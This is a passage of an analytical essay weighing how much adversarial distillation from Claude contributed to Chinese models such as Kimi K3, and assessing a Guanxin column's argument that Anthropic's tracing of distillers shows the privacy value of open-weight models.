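Turning tokens into ability is the harder part. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A lab without its own training process for a skill can gain a great deal by quickly distilling a model that has the skill, and Claude was especially useful for teaching multi-step work in early 2026. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A lab could use a leading model's answers to such problems for a first round of training, but it would still have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before its own model came near the level of Kimi K3.

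Outside assessments of K3 mostly agree that distillation was not the main cause of its success. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that adversarial distillation made a relatively small contribution at most, and later that Claude Fable had probably come out too late to serve as a teacher. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a LessWrong essay, instead calls distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" and suggests that most of it came from Fable. But it also finds K3's practical performance close to what one would expect of a Chinese model of its size, which leaves less for distillation to explain.

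Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI leaderboard company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the view that Chinese labs merely distil. K3's high ranking is some evidence of skill, but it can't settle the question alone, because a distilled model can also score well and, according to the LessWrong essay, K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice.

American officials have made much larger claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas on 8 September, according to the Associated Press, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Lambert had already given a counterexample in February: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributed much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. This shows that a student model can surpass its teacher, but not that a Chinese lab is likely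 to do so, because Anthropic had full access to the teacher and could use unreleased models. Lambert also thought it unlikely.

The security agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. That inference is weak because buying answers costs little compared with training a leading model, and, as the LessWrong essay observes, Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little.

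Reuters reported the same disagreement in November. A US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. One factor among several can still be the largest, so the disagreement is about how much distillation contributed, and Reuters reported no measurement from either side. All three sources were anonymous, and each side had an obvious interest in its answer. The labs that could measure the effect, by training a model with and without answers from American models, have no reason to publish the result.

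The official's claim looks too strong on present evidence. Lambert's objections are specific, and Kevin Xu, who thinks the accused labs did distil, attributed the distillation to a shortage of good data, which is only one of the things a lab needs. But the Chinese reply is also too broad if it covers MiniMax. Claude's answers might explain much of how MiniMax's model learned to program, but very little of China's overall progress.

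### Guanxin's case for open models

The Guanxin columnist accepted Anthropic's claim to have identified individual researchers and used it to criticize the company. In the passage that ChinaTalk translates, the columnist argued that a company that can identify DeepSeek's staff can identify any customer, and can "monitor, judge, and punish you at any time" in the name of security. The columnist concluded that customers of closed services must trust a company they can't check, and that Anthropic had become the "most powerful advertisement for open-source AI".

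This fits poorly with the complaint that Anthropic had proved nothing, because the advertisement is most effective if the tracing was accurate. Guanxin could reply that a provider's ability to look is reason enough for customers to worry, and that being misidentified would be even worse for them.

The first step is sound. Anthropic described what the prompts asked for, including questions about dissidents and party leaders, which goes beyond metadata. Any company that runs a model on its own computers has to process the text of each request and may be able to keep and read it.

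Generalizing from DeepSeek's staff to every customer needs more care, because Anthropic was investigating accounts that it believed were fraudulent. A bank can examine suspicious transfers without spying on all its customers, though it could spy on them, and they depend on its rules and restraint. Guanxin's point about dependence still holds, but the claim that privacy is wholly unprotected is too strong. Contracts and privacy laws give customers some protection, even if they can't easily see whether a provider complies.

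Later events supported Guanxin's argument about what the columnist called the right to know. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. When the security agencies recommended a similar tactic in September, The Next Web pointed out that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

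ChinaTalk called Guanxin's argument "a bit presumptuous", because the developers of open models also sell access to them online and can see about as much of their customers' work as Anthropic can. Someone who uses Kimi through Moonshot's website sends their requests to Moonshot, even if the model's weights are public. ChinaTalk also notes that Chinese companies have to hand over user data if the government asks. A customer worried about surveillance might therefore gain nothing by moving from Claude to a Chinese company's online service.

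Open weights let customers choose who hosts the model. Cursor, for example, used Kimi through the American company Fireworks AI. With this arrangement, the host can see the requests but Moonshot need not see them, and a customer who distrusts one host can use the same model through another. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners can offer Claude.

ChinaTalk allows that Guanxin's central claim may be about models that people run on their own machines, and for those models the argument holds. Requests don't have to leave the user's machines, so the developer can't read them, trace them to an employee, close the account or secretly worsen the answers. Users still have to watch the software around the model, because an assistant that searches the web sends its searches to an outside service.

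Few people can do this with the best models. According to The Information, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, as is common, they occupy 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing text takes more. A bank or a large manufacturer could afford that. Most individuals would have to settle for a much smaller model or go back to someone else's online service.

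Self-hosting also does little for the right to know what a model was trained on, because the downloaded weights don't reveal it. That is why outsiders were still arguing about Claude's part in K3's training after the model's release.

The privacy that Guanxin values is also what worried Anthropic in February, when it warned that open release would spread a distilled model's dangerous capabilities beyond any government's control. Nobody can stop a user from working on a weapon without being able to see what that user is doing. Anthropic later said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Guanxin and Anthropic therefore have little to disagree about when a model helps a company write its invoices or check its code. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Guanxin would have to explain why the user's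 privacy should come first, and the passage ChinaTalk translates contains no such explanation.
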